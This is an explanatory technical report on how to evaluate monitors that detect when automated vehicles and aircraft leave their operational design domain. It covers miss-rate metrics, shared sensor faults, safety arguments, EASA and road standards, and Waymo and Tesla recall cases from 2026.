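Researchers usually report how well a monitor classifies single frames. Accuracy is the share of frames it classifies correctly. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen frame from outside the ODD gets a higher score than a randomly chosen frame from inside it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

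Accuracy is an almost useless measure of the monitor when ODD exits are rare. If the vehicle leaves its ODD for one minute every 1,000 hours, one frame in 60,000 comes from outside the ODD, so a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99.998% accurate.

The share of frames outside the ODD that a monitor flags can be just as misleading. Suppose two monitors are tested on the same 100 exits from the ODD, each lasting 60 seconds at ten frames per second. The alarm must come within 3.3 seconds, as for the car in the fog, and neither monitor flags any frames inside the ODD.

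| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Flags nothing for 5 seconds after each exit, then every frame | In 99 exits, flags frames for 10 seconds, starting 1 second after the exit; flags nothing in the remaining exit |
| Outside frames flagged | 92% | 16.5% |
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Exits missed | 100 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

Monitor A is useless for this car, although it does far better on both frame scores. Monitor B stops flagging frames after 10 seconds, which does no harm because its first alarm has already started the fallback.

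Treating correlated frames as independent causes a further error. The 100 exits contain 60,000 frames but provide only 100 trials. Monitor A fails to flag about 8% of the outside frames, and it misses the deadline every time because these errors all occur at the start of each exit. If the errors were independent, the chance of failing to flag 33 frames in a row, and so missing the deadline, would be 0.08³³, which is practically zero.

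AUROC also covers every alarm threshold, including many that no developer would use. If each flagged frame sets off an alarm, one false alarm per 100 hours allows only one false flag in 3.6 million frames. False-positive rates that low account for less than a millionth of the area under the curve, so two monitors with almost identical AUROCs can perform very differently at the thresholds a developer would use. The measures in the runway study (safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost) also counted single images, so they do not give the miss probability either.

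Counting exits requires a few rules, which developers should write down before the test:

- An exit starts when the reference measurement crosses the limit, and crossings within, say, 30 seconds of each other count as one exit.
- The monitor catches the exit if its alarm starts before the deadline.
- An early alarm counts as correct only if the exit follows within a set time. Otherwise, a monitor with a permanent alarm would catch every exit.
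- A continuous alarm counts as one alarm, however many frames it lasts.

The results should always include both the miss probability and the number of false alarms per hour, since a developer can improve either one by letting the other get worse.

### One dirty camera

The harm rate formula uses the probability of harm *after a miss*, which may be much higher than after an average exit because a single fault can make the monitor miss the exit and the driving system fail at the same time.

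As an illustration, suppose dirt covers the camera in 0.5% of exits, and both the monitor and the obstacle detector depend on that camera. When the camera is dirty, the monitor misses every exit, and half of those exits lead to harm. When the camera is clean, the monitor misses 0.5% of exits, and 1% of those misses lead to harm.

The overall miss probability is just under 1%, so the monitor meets its requirement. But the harm rate is

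10⁻³ × (0.995 × 0.005 × 0.01 + 0.005 × 1 × 0.5) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour,

about 25 times the target. Nearly all of it comes from the dirty camera. A team that measured the miss probability and the harm probability in separate tests, both with clean cameras, would not discover this.

The monitor and the system it checks can share causes of failure other than cameras. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a software module that calculates temperature in Celsius for a system that expects Fahrenheit. At 40 °C, the system would read the air temperature as 40 °F, or about 4 °C. If the monitor used the same module, it would not raise an alarm for excessive heat. The two may also share a power supply, a map or a gap in their training data.

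On the DLR drone, Torens and colleagues reduced the problem by monitoring altitude and position with sensors other than the detector's camera. Their image statistics still came from that camera, which makes sense because its images are the most direct evidence of dirt on its lens. A separate sensor is better for measuring fog because it still works when the camera's lens is dirty. A car that needs to detect both dirt and fog should have both kinds of check.

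Developers can look for shared causes of failure by repeating staged exits from the operational design domain with a fault such as a dirty lens or a frozen image. They should record whether the monitor and the driving system fail in the same runs, since their separate failure rates do not show how often the failures coincide.

### The argument for a safe exit

Test results need a safety argument to connect them to a claim about the vehicle. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) works through such an argument for ODD exits, using the example of an automated truck that drives between logistics hubs. The part of the truck's ODD that the paper describes includes motorways and slip roads and excludes heavy snowfall.

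They use Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which a broad claim branches into narrower ones until each ends in evidence. The broad claim is that the truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. It depends on three narrower claims. Loba and colleagues mark where evidence belongs but do not specify tests, so the evidence in this table is a suggestion:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
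|---|---|
| The system determines the ODD parameters correctly, here the road type and the snowfall | Comparisons with a trusted reference for each parameter, especially near its limit, such as snowfall readings from a weather station beside the road |
| The system compares these values with the permitted conditions and correctly classifies an exit | Review and thorough testing of the comparison logic, including values exactly at a limit, missing values and wrong units |
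| An exit, once classified, leads to a minimal risk manoeuvre, the fallback that brings the truck to a safe state | Staged exits in which a real alarm starts the real manoeuvre, including in worsening weather and with a damaged sensor |

Loba and colleagues added the claim about the manoeuvre for the truck because the general template they started with lacked it. Without that claim, they could show that the truck recognises heavy snow but not that it then responds. They conclude that developers should also correct the template, so that the next project does not have the same gap.

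The argument is still incomplete as a checklist. None of the three claims sets a time limit, so a truck that correctly recognises heavy snow two minutes too late would satisfy them as worded. A developer would need to add a claim that the alarm comes within the permitted detection delay. The argument also lacks claims that the limits are in the right place, that false alarms do not cause too much harm, and that a single fault cannot make both the monitor and the manoeuvre fail. Loba and colleagues call their example minimal, and its purpose is to show how an argument develops.

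They also propose indicators for checking the claims in service. One is the share of heavy snowfall that the system fails to detect, and another is how often a triggered manoeuvre brings the truck to a safe state. They set no threshold for either. The calculation at the start of this section could supply one for the snowfall indicator, provided the developers count late detections as failures.

Testing the claims separately can require more evidence than testing the whole chain. If developers divide the 1% equally between wrong parameter values and wrong classification, they need 598 trials without a failure for each, compared with 299 exits for the whole chain. However, the comparison logic is ordinary software, and engineers can often check every case that matters rather than a sample, so they can allot most of the 1% to the sensors.

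Loba and colleagues warn that teams who collect evidence before they build the safety argument tend to fit the argument to whatever evidence they have, a bias they link to serious incidents in aviation. For example, a team with an excellent AUROC may end up arguing that a high AUROC makes the truck safe. If the team started from the claim about the truck, it would see early on that it needs exits with known start times.

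*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification* proposes updating part of the safety argument while the vehicle drives, whereas most safety arguments are fixed before the vehicle goes into service. The method is for a self-parking car, which is required not to hit a pedestrian while the car is moving. A Bayesian network, which links causes and effects by probabilities, combines current measurements such as fog and lighting with uncertainty about the data and the model. It estimates how likely the object detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is. This could help the car slow down before conditions reach a limit. But the estimate depends on the probabilities in the network, which developers would still need to test against real exits from the operational design domain.

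### Covering the whole ODD

A monitor that recognises every exit from the ODD is of little use if the system is unsafe inside it. EASA therefore expects test data to cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", but does not specify how to measure completeness. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure it.

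They divide the range of each parameter into intervals, called bins, and check whether the tests include at least one data point in every relevant combination of bins. Their example is VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system with five parameters:

| Parameter | Number of bins |
|---|---|
| Height difference between the aircraft | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical rate | 32 |
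| Time to closest approach | 60 |
| Previous advice | 9 |

This gives 55,296,000 combinations. The team reduced them to 192,000 by using one bin each for the previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical rate, since the other aircraft flew level in all their scenarios.

They then removed combinations that they judged could not lead to a near collision, which they define as a height difference of less than 100 feet. At the maximum vertical rate of 3,200 feet per minute, an aircraft can climb or descend about 533 feet in 10 seconds, so only height differences up to about 633 feet matter when 10 seconds are left. When about 26 seconds or more are left, the whole range of 1,500 feet matters. The team also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. These steps left 76,416 combinations.

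The existing test data had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2,001 of those combinations, or 2.62%. This is unsurprising because the scenarios were not designed for coverage, but it shows that a large data set can still lack variety. The method also lists the missing combinations, which developers can turn into new tests.

Some of the reductions are harder to accept than others. The limit based on climb rate follows from the ODD's limits. Removing aircraft that are moving apart is less safe, because the tests should find wrong advice that could turn them back towards each other. Covering all 76,416 combinations would still leave out every encounter in which the other aircraft climbs or descends. Stefani and colleagues explain how to adapt the height limit for such encounters, but including them would require many more combinations.

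Coverage also does not show that the system works. As Stefani and colleagues point out, a combination counts as covered once a single data point falls into it, whatever the system did there. One successful test shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure probability is below 95%. Showing that it is below 1% in every combination would take 299 independent successes in each, or about 23 million in total, which may be possible in a fast simulation but not in flight.

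The most useful combinations for the monitor are those at the edge of the ODD. Developers could use the same grid to list the ways conditions can cross a limit, then check that their simulated and staged exits include each one.

### What EASA asks for

EASA's 2024 guidance for machine learning contains four objectives that bear directly on ODD monitors. As EASA words them, the applicant (the company seeking approval) should:

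- design the system so that it can monitor whether its inputs are within the specified operational boundaries, in both range and distribution (EXP-05);
- give the user information about unsafe operating conditions so that the user can take corrective action "in a timely manner" (EXP-19);
- determine, once the other work is defined, whether an additional layer of protection is necessary to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level (SRM-01);
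- establish that protection if it is necessary (SRM-02).

None of these objectives contains a number. "Timely" could mean half a second or half a minute, and the applicant has to justify the choice. EXP-05 is still demanding, because a monitor that only checks that each value is within range does not satisfy the part about distribution.

Related objectives are for applicants to record the monitor's output and train users to respond to it. These records can later help establish whether an alarm was correct, but they will not show an exit the monitor missed unless they also include the operating conditions.

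Torens and colleagues describe how their drone could meet EXP-19. A warning light comes on when the monitor rejects an image, and a counter shows how many images it has rejected in total and in the last 30 seconds. The pilot also sees the camera image. They do not specify how many rejections require the pilot to abort the flight, so the reliability of this fallback depends partly on the pilot's judgement.

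For SRM-02, they propose switching off the machine-learned component and handing control to a pilot. EASA's expected method of compliance also calls for independence between the protective measures, which is the right response to the dirty-camera problem. Torens and colleagues ask whether the component may switch back on after conditions recover, which EASA's method leaves open. If a single ODD exit disables the component for the rest of the flight, frequent exits would make it almost useless.

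*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework* notes that EASA sets objectives without prescribing the tools or methods for meeting them, and that aviation had no certification process for AI-based systems as of February 2026. Developers can therefore choose a suitable method, but two applicants could present very different evidence for the same objective.

### Rules and standards in late 2026

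EASA is turning its guidance into rules in two steps. It published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that responds to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had yet to respond in September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

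In a September paper, EASA (2026) suggests questions for aviation authorities to ask applicants, including how a system detects deteriorating performance and changes in its data after deployment. EASA also wants the amount of evidence to match the safety risk. The paper gives no numerical requirement for monitors.

SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are jointly writing a machine learning standard for aviation, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. In August 2025, they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and use cases should follow in June 2027. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) calls it a process standard, meaning it deals mainly with how companies develop and approve products, not with how well a particular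 monitor has to perform.

For road vehicles, three published documents are relevant:

- **ISO 21448** (2022) covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design or sensors cannot cope with the situation. An undetected ODD exit is a typical example. Developers define their own criteria for acceptable risk and have to keep the risk acceptable after release.
- **ISO/PAS 8800** (2024) covers AI in road vehicles and guides developers in building a safety argument for it. Loba and colleagues note its warning that some operating conditions may affect whether such an argument remains valid.
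- **UL 4600** (2023) covers autonomous products and is built around the safety argument. It also uses safety performance indicators, such as those proposed for the truck, to check in service whether the claims still hold.

None of these three is known to set a maximum miss probability or false-alarm rate for ODD monitors. A single number would not suit every vehicle, because the requirement depends on how often the vehicle leaves its ODD and what happens when it does. However, setting the requirement for each vehicle means an authority has to judge each developer's estimates of both, and an optimistic estimate relaxes the requirement.

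Aviation has numerical safety targets for whole aircraft systems, and EASA considers its existing safety requirements valid for systems that contain AI. For large aeroplanes, the usual target for a catastrophic failure is about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. If an aircraft leaves its operational design domain once per 1,000 flight hours, and the chance of catastrophe is 1% when the monitor misses an exit, the monitor can miss at most 0.01% of exits. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 29,956 independent exits without a miss, or about 30 million flight hours if developers relied only on exits that occur naturally in flight.

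## What vehicles in service show about missed limits

When a vehicle in service keeps driving outside its ODD, one of four things has gone wrong: nobody had specified the limit, the vehicle did not sense that conditions had crossed it, it sensed this too late, or it responded wrongly. Each failure needs a different fix. For example, a better camera does not help a vehicle that recognises a hazard but responds wrongly.

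Much of the public evidence comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. In 2026 it received two recall reports about such limits from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, and it stepped up an investigation of Tesla's driver assistance. A recall of driving software usually means an update or a new operating rule. It covers every vehicle that ran the software, which can be thousands even if only one failed.

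### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept the car away, but nobody was hurt (The Washington Times, 2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because of this one event. In its recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that on higher-speed roads the vehicle "may slow but not stop" when it detects a potentially untraversable flooded lane.

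The car sensed the water at least well enough to slow down, so the main failure was its response. Slowing down is reasonable for a puddle, and a car that stopped for every wet patch on a fast road would be a hazard. But water hides the road surface, and a car often can't tell how deep the water is, which is a reason to treat unknown conditions as outside the operational design domain.

A limit was probably missing too, because on the day of the event Waymo changed the "approved scope of operation", its term for something close to an ODD, to exclude additional conditions in which a higher-speed road was likely to flood. The weather-related controls and map changes it used keep cars away from probable floods, but Waymo does not describe them as changing what a car does when it meets one. A car that meets a flood from a burst water main on a dry day could therefore still respond in the same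 way.

Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May. NHTSA asked for an amended report describing that remedy, but Waymo appears not to have filed one by early December.

### Closed freeway lanes in Phoenix and the Bay Area

The second recall covers 3,871 vehicles and 13 events in which Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones. Waymo filed it with NHTSA on 17 June and amended it on 2 July. The dates below come from the amended version, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

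| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car passes a ramp closure sign and enters a planned construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five more cars do the same |
| 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee starts to review the six events, and then restricts freeway driving until it has measures in place |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
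| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 16 June | The software update begins |
| 25 June | Freeway driving starts to resume |
| 29 June | All vehicles capable of driverless operation have the update |

In Phoenix, the cars did not detect the freeway closures because they did not recognise the closure signs. The closures were planned, so a car with an up-to-date list of them would not have needed to read the signs. A monitor that combined evidence over time might also have detected the closures despite the missed signs, since a closed freeway usually has other clues, such as cones, machinery and an absence of traffic.

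The Bay Area events are harder to classify because Waymo does not break the seven down by cause. It says the software failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second cause is a wrong response, since a car may recognise the cones correctly and still steer between them to avoid something its software ranks as more dangerous.

The remedy includes new software that recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also improved how it identifies planned zones and made more remote assistance available to cars that still enter one. In a statement quoted in EVwire's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis and pulls them from highways*, the company said that it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily and notified regulators itself.

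The thirteen events happened on only three days, and events on the same day may share a cause, so they may provide less evidence than their number suggests. Fixing one known way of crossing a limit can leave others open. The first round of measures, which followed the Phoenix events, improved awareness of freeway closures but did not prevent the Bay Area events, in which cars entered closed lanes from the lane beside them.

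State regulators barred Waymo's fleet from California freeways on 17 November after a series of safety incidents, according to a single local report, Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). If the report is right, freeway driving in the state lasted less than five months after the repair.

### Flooded streets in San Francisco

On 18 November, a storm flooded two lanes of Oak Street in San Francisco. A Waymo car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes that other drivers could still use (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Unlike in San Antonio, the car did not drive into the flood, so its alarm may well have been correct and in time. The fallback caused the trouble, because a stop that protects an empty car can hold up everyone else on the street, including any ambulance.

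The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) lists a second car that was disabled at another junction. If that car drove into water before it stopped, its alarm came too late or its response was wrong. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) describes several cars causing traffic jams.

Waymo said it had tracked the storm in advance and had already reduced its fleet. But it did not pause its Bay Area service until around 11 a.m., after cars were stuck.

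Five days later, Waymo agreed to pause its San Francisco service ahead of expected heavy rain and king tides (unusually high tides) (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). The pause began at 4 a.m. on 23 November with no end date (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). This works like a predictive monitor for a whole city. It avoids stranded cars but also stops service on every street that stays dry.

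### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes while the driver remains responsible. It relies only on cameras to see the road. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection system", in effect an ODD monitor for visibility, meant to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough and to warn the driver.

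NHTSA began investigating this system in October 2024, after four reported crashes. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). The analysis includes nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

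In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. These are failures at the second and third points, where a condition is not sensed or is sensed too late. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes of the same kind, and in each, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The monitor and the driving function depend on the same cameras, so glare can disable both, like the dirty lens in the earlier example.

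The alert may also have become easier for drivers to miss, and prompt detection is of little use if they do not notice the warning. In a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla to explain a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In the document that closed the first phase of the investigation, NHTSA also records Tesla's public claim that a "direct photon-counting" technique eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The claim does not cover fog or dust.

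Tesla's public statements set no clear visibility limit for FSD. Its website says that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. But when a user wrote that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA has asked whether this and 14 other statements match what the system can do, and which conditions the system cannot recognise. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* reports that Tesla did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment on the upgraded investigation.

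As far as is publicly known, the investigation is still open. An engineering analysis is the last step before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). Tesla's answers to the letter's 24 requests were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September to complete eight of them, including the one on individual crashes. No recall was publicly known by early December.

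### What the public records leave out

These filings contain little about how the monitors work. The field for describing the cause is blank in both recall reports. Nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the car in San Antonio had a water-depth threshold that was set too high or had no threshold at all.

The records also omit the exits that a monitor caught in time, so a crash count alone can't show what share of exits it missed. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of missed exits end in a crash and that a fleet has had nine crashes, which implies about 900 missed exits. The monitor missed 1% of exits if the fleet left its ODD 90,000 times, but 90% if it left 1,000 times. Only the operator has the data to determine which is the case.

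Even the crash count may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from searching uniformly for relevant crashes, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Markey, a car sends no data if the crash destroys its communication system, so the worst events may be missing. Companies can also have details removed from published federal crash records, a problem Hill and Parkinson (2026) encountered in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

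News reports have a different bias, toward cars that have stopped, because a stationary robotaxi in a flooded street is easy to photograph. The car may have stopped because its monitor worked or because its software got stuck, and distinguishing the two requires the car's own record of what it detected and when.

### Logging alarms and exits

An operator can avoid most of these gaps by logging every alarm and every exit that someone discovers afterwards. NHTSA's letter to Tesla is a useful model for the entries. It asks for four intervals:

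- from the moment an obscured view first appears to the moment the system recognises it
- from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage
- from first detection to the driver's alert
- from the alert to disengagement

The letter also asks for software versions, alarm thresholds, counts of correct and false detections, and the miles driven in each mode. Alarm counts mean little without the mileage, and the software version matters because an update changes the monitor under test. In March, NHTSA still did not know which Tesla vehicles had the updated detection system.

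With these times and an independent record of the conditions, an operator can sort each failure:

| What the log and a later review show | What failed | Repairs to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Every listed parameter was in range, but the conditions were ones nobody had validated | The limit was never written | Add a parameter, or exclude the place or time |
| A parameter was out of range and no alarm followed | The condition was not sensed | Add a sensor or an outside source of data |
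| The alarm came after the deadline for the fallback | It was sensed too late | Raise the alarm limit, detect faster or drive more slowly |
| The alarm came in time, and harm or a blockage followed | The response was wrong | Change the fallback |

One event can belong in two rows, as the San Antonio flood probably does.

### Estimating misses from recorded drives

The simplest way to find missed exits is to save random stretches of driving in which the monitor raised no alert and have people review them. Reviewers can see later frames that the monitor didn't have at the time. Fog that was doubtful at one moment may be obvious 30 seconds later, and the reviewer can then work backwards to the moment when visibility fell below the limit.

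Suppose a monitor catches 200 exits from the operational design domain in time, and the fleet also drives 100,000 hours without an alarm (the figures here and below are illustrative). Reviewers check 1,000 of those alarm-free hours at random and find two missed exits. At that rate, the monitor missed about 200 exits, half of all that occurred. Reviewers who looked only at the alarms would have found only the 200 exits it caught.

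With only two exits, however, the 95% range for the miss probability is wide, from about 11% to 78%. Weather records can narrow it. For example, they might mark 2,000 of the silent hours as foggy or very wet. If nearly all the misses fall in those hours, reviewing 1,000 of them would turn up about 100 misses and narrow the range to roughly 46% to 53% for the same amount of work. The sample should still include some clear-weather hours, because weather records don't show whether a lens was dirty.

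Operators can also replay recordings through a slower and more powerful program than the car could run, and count how many of the exits it finds had set off the monitor. This is cheaper than human review but tends to flatter the monitor, since both programs find the same exits easy. Suppose there are 100 exits into dense fog and 100 into light fog:

| | Dense fog | Light fog | All exits |
|---|---|---|---|
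| Exits the monitor really missed | 5% | 50% | 27.5% |
| Exits the replay program finds | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Estimated miss probability, if the two programs' errors are independent within each kind of fog | 5% | 50% | 13% |

The combined estimate is less than half the true figure because the replay program misses most of the light-fog exits that the monitor also had difficulty detecting. Separate estimates for each kind of exit, weighted by how common each kind is, would correct this if human reviewers supplied the weights.

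Developers can also use replay to judge a repair. Tesla made this kind of judgement when it estimated that its update might have affected three of nine crashes. Developers should run the new version on ordinary drives as well, to count its false alarms. NHTSA also asks Tesla whether changes made to reduce false braking caused the system to miss more.

### Weather data and limits for a whole fleet

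A fleet operator can find missed limits by comparing what its cars report. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes each vehicle as a mobile weather station that shares its readings with the other cars in the city. If nine cars report fog on a road within ten minutes and a tenth reports nothing, the tenth has probably missed it. Shared alarms can also protect cars that have yet to arrive. In Phoenix, one Waymo car entered a closed freeway, and five more did the same eight days later, before the company restricted freeway driving.

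Forecasts allow the operator to act before any car meets the condition, and they do not depend on the cars' cameras. Acting early can reduce exits from the operational design domain, which reduces harm even with the same monitor. But the remaining exits are the ones nobody forecast, and those may be harder than average for the monitor to detect. Forecasts are also coarse. They can predict heavy rain over San Francisco but not which manhole on Oak Street will overflow.

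A restriction can also be a false alarm, which the operator should log like any other. After a pause, the operator can compare the forecast with the flooding that occurred. A paused fleet collects no readings, so the comparison requires data from road sensors, city flood reports or a few cars with human drivers.

The operator should then use the results to revise the written limits. Tightening a limit is easier than loosening one, and Waymo did it within a day in San Antonio. A fall in incidents afterwards does not show that the monitor has improved, because the cars also encounter fewer floods. Loosening a limit requires evidence from conditions beyond it, which normal service cannot supply. A fleet that always stops at 150 metres of visibility collects no data on driving at 140, so the operator first has to send out test cars with trained drivers.
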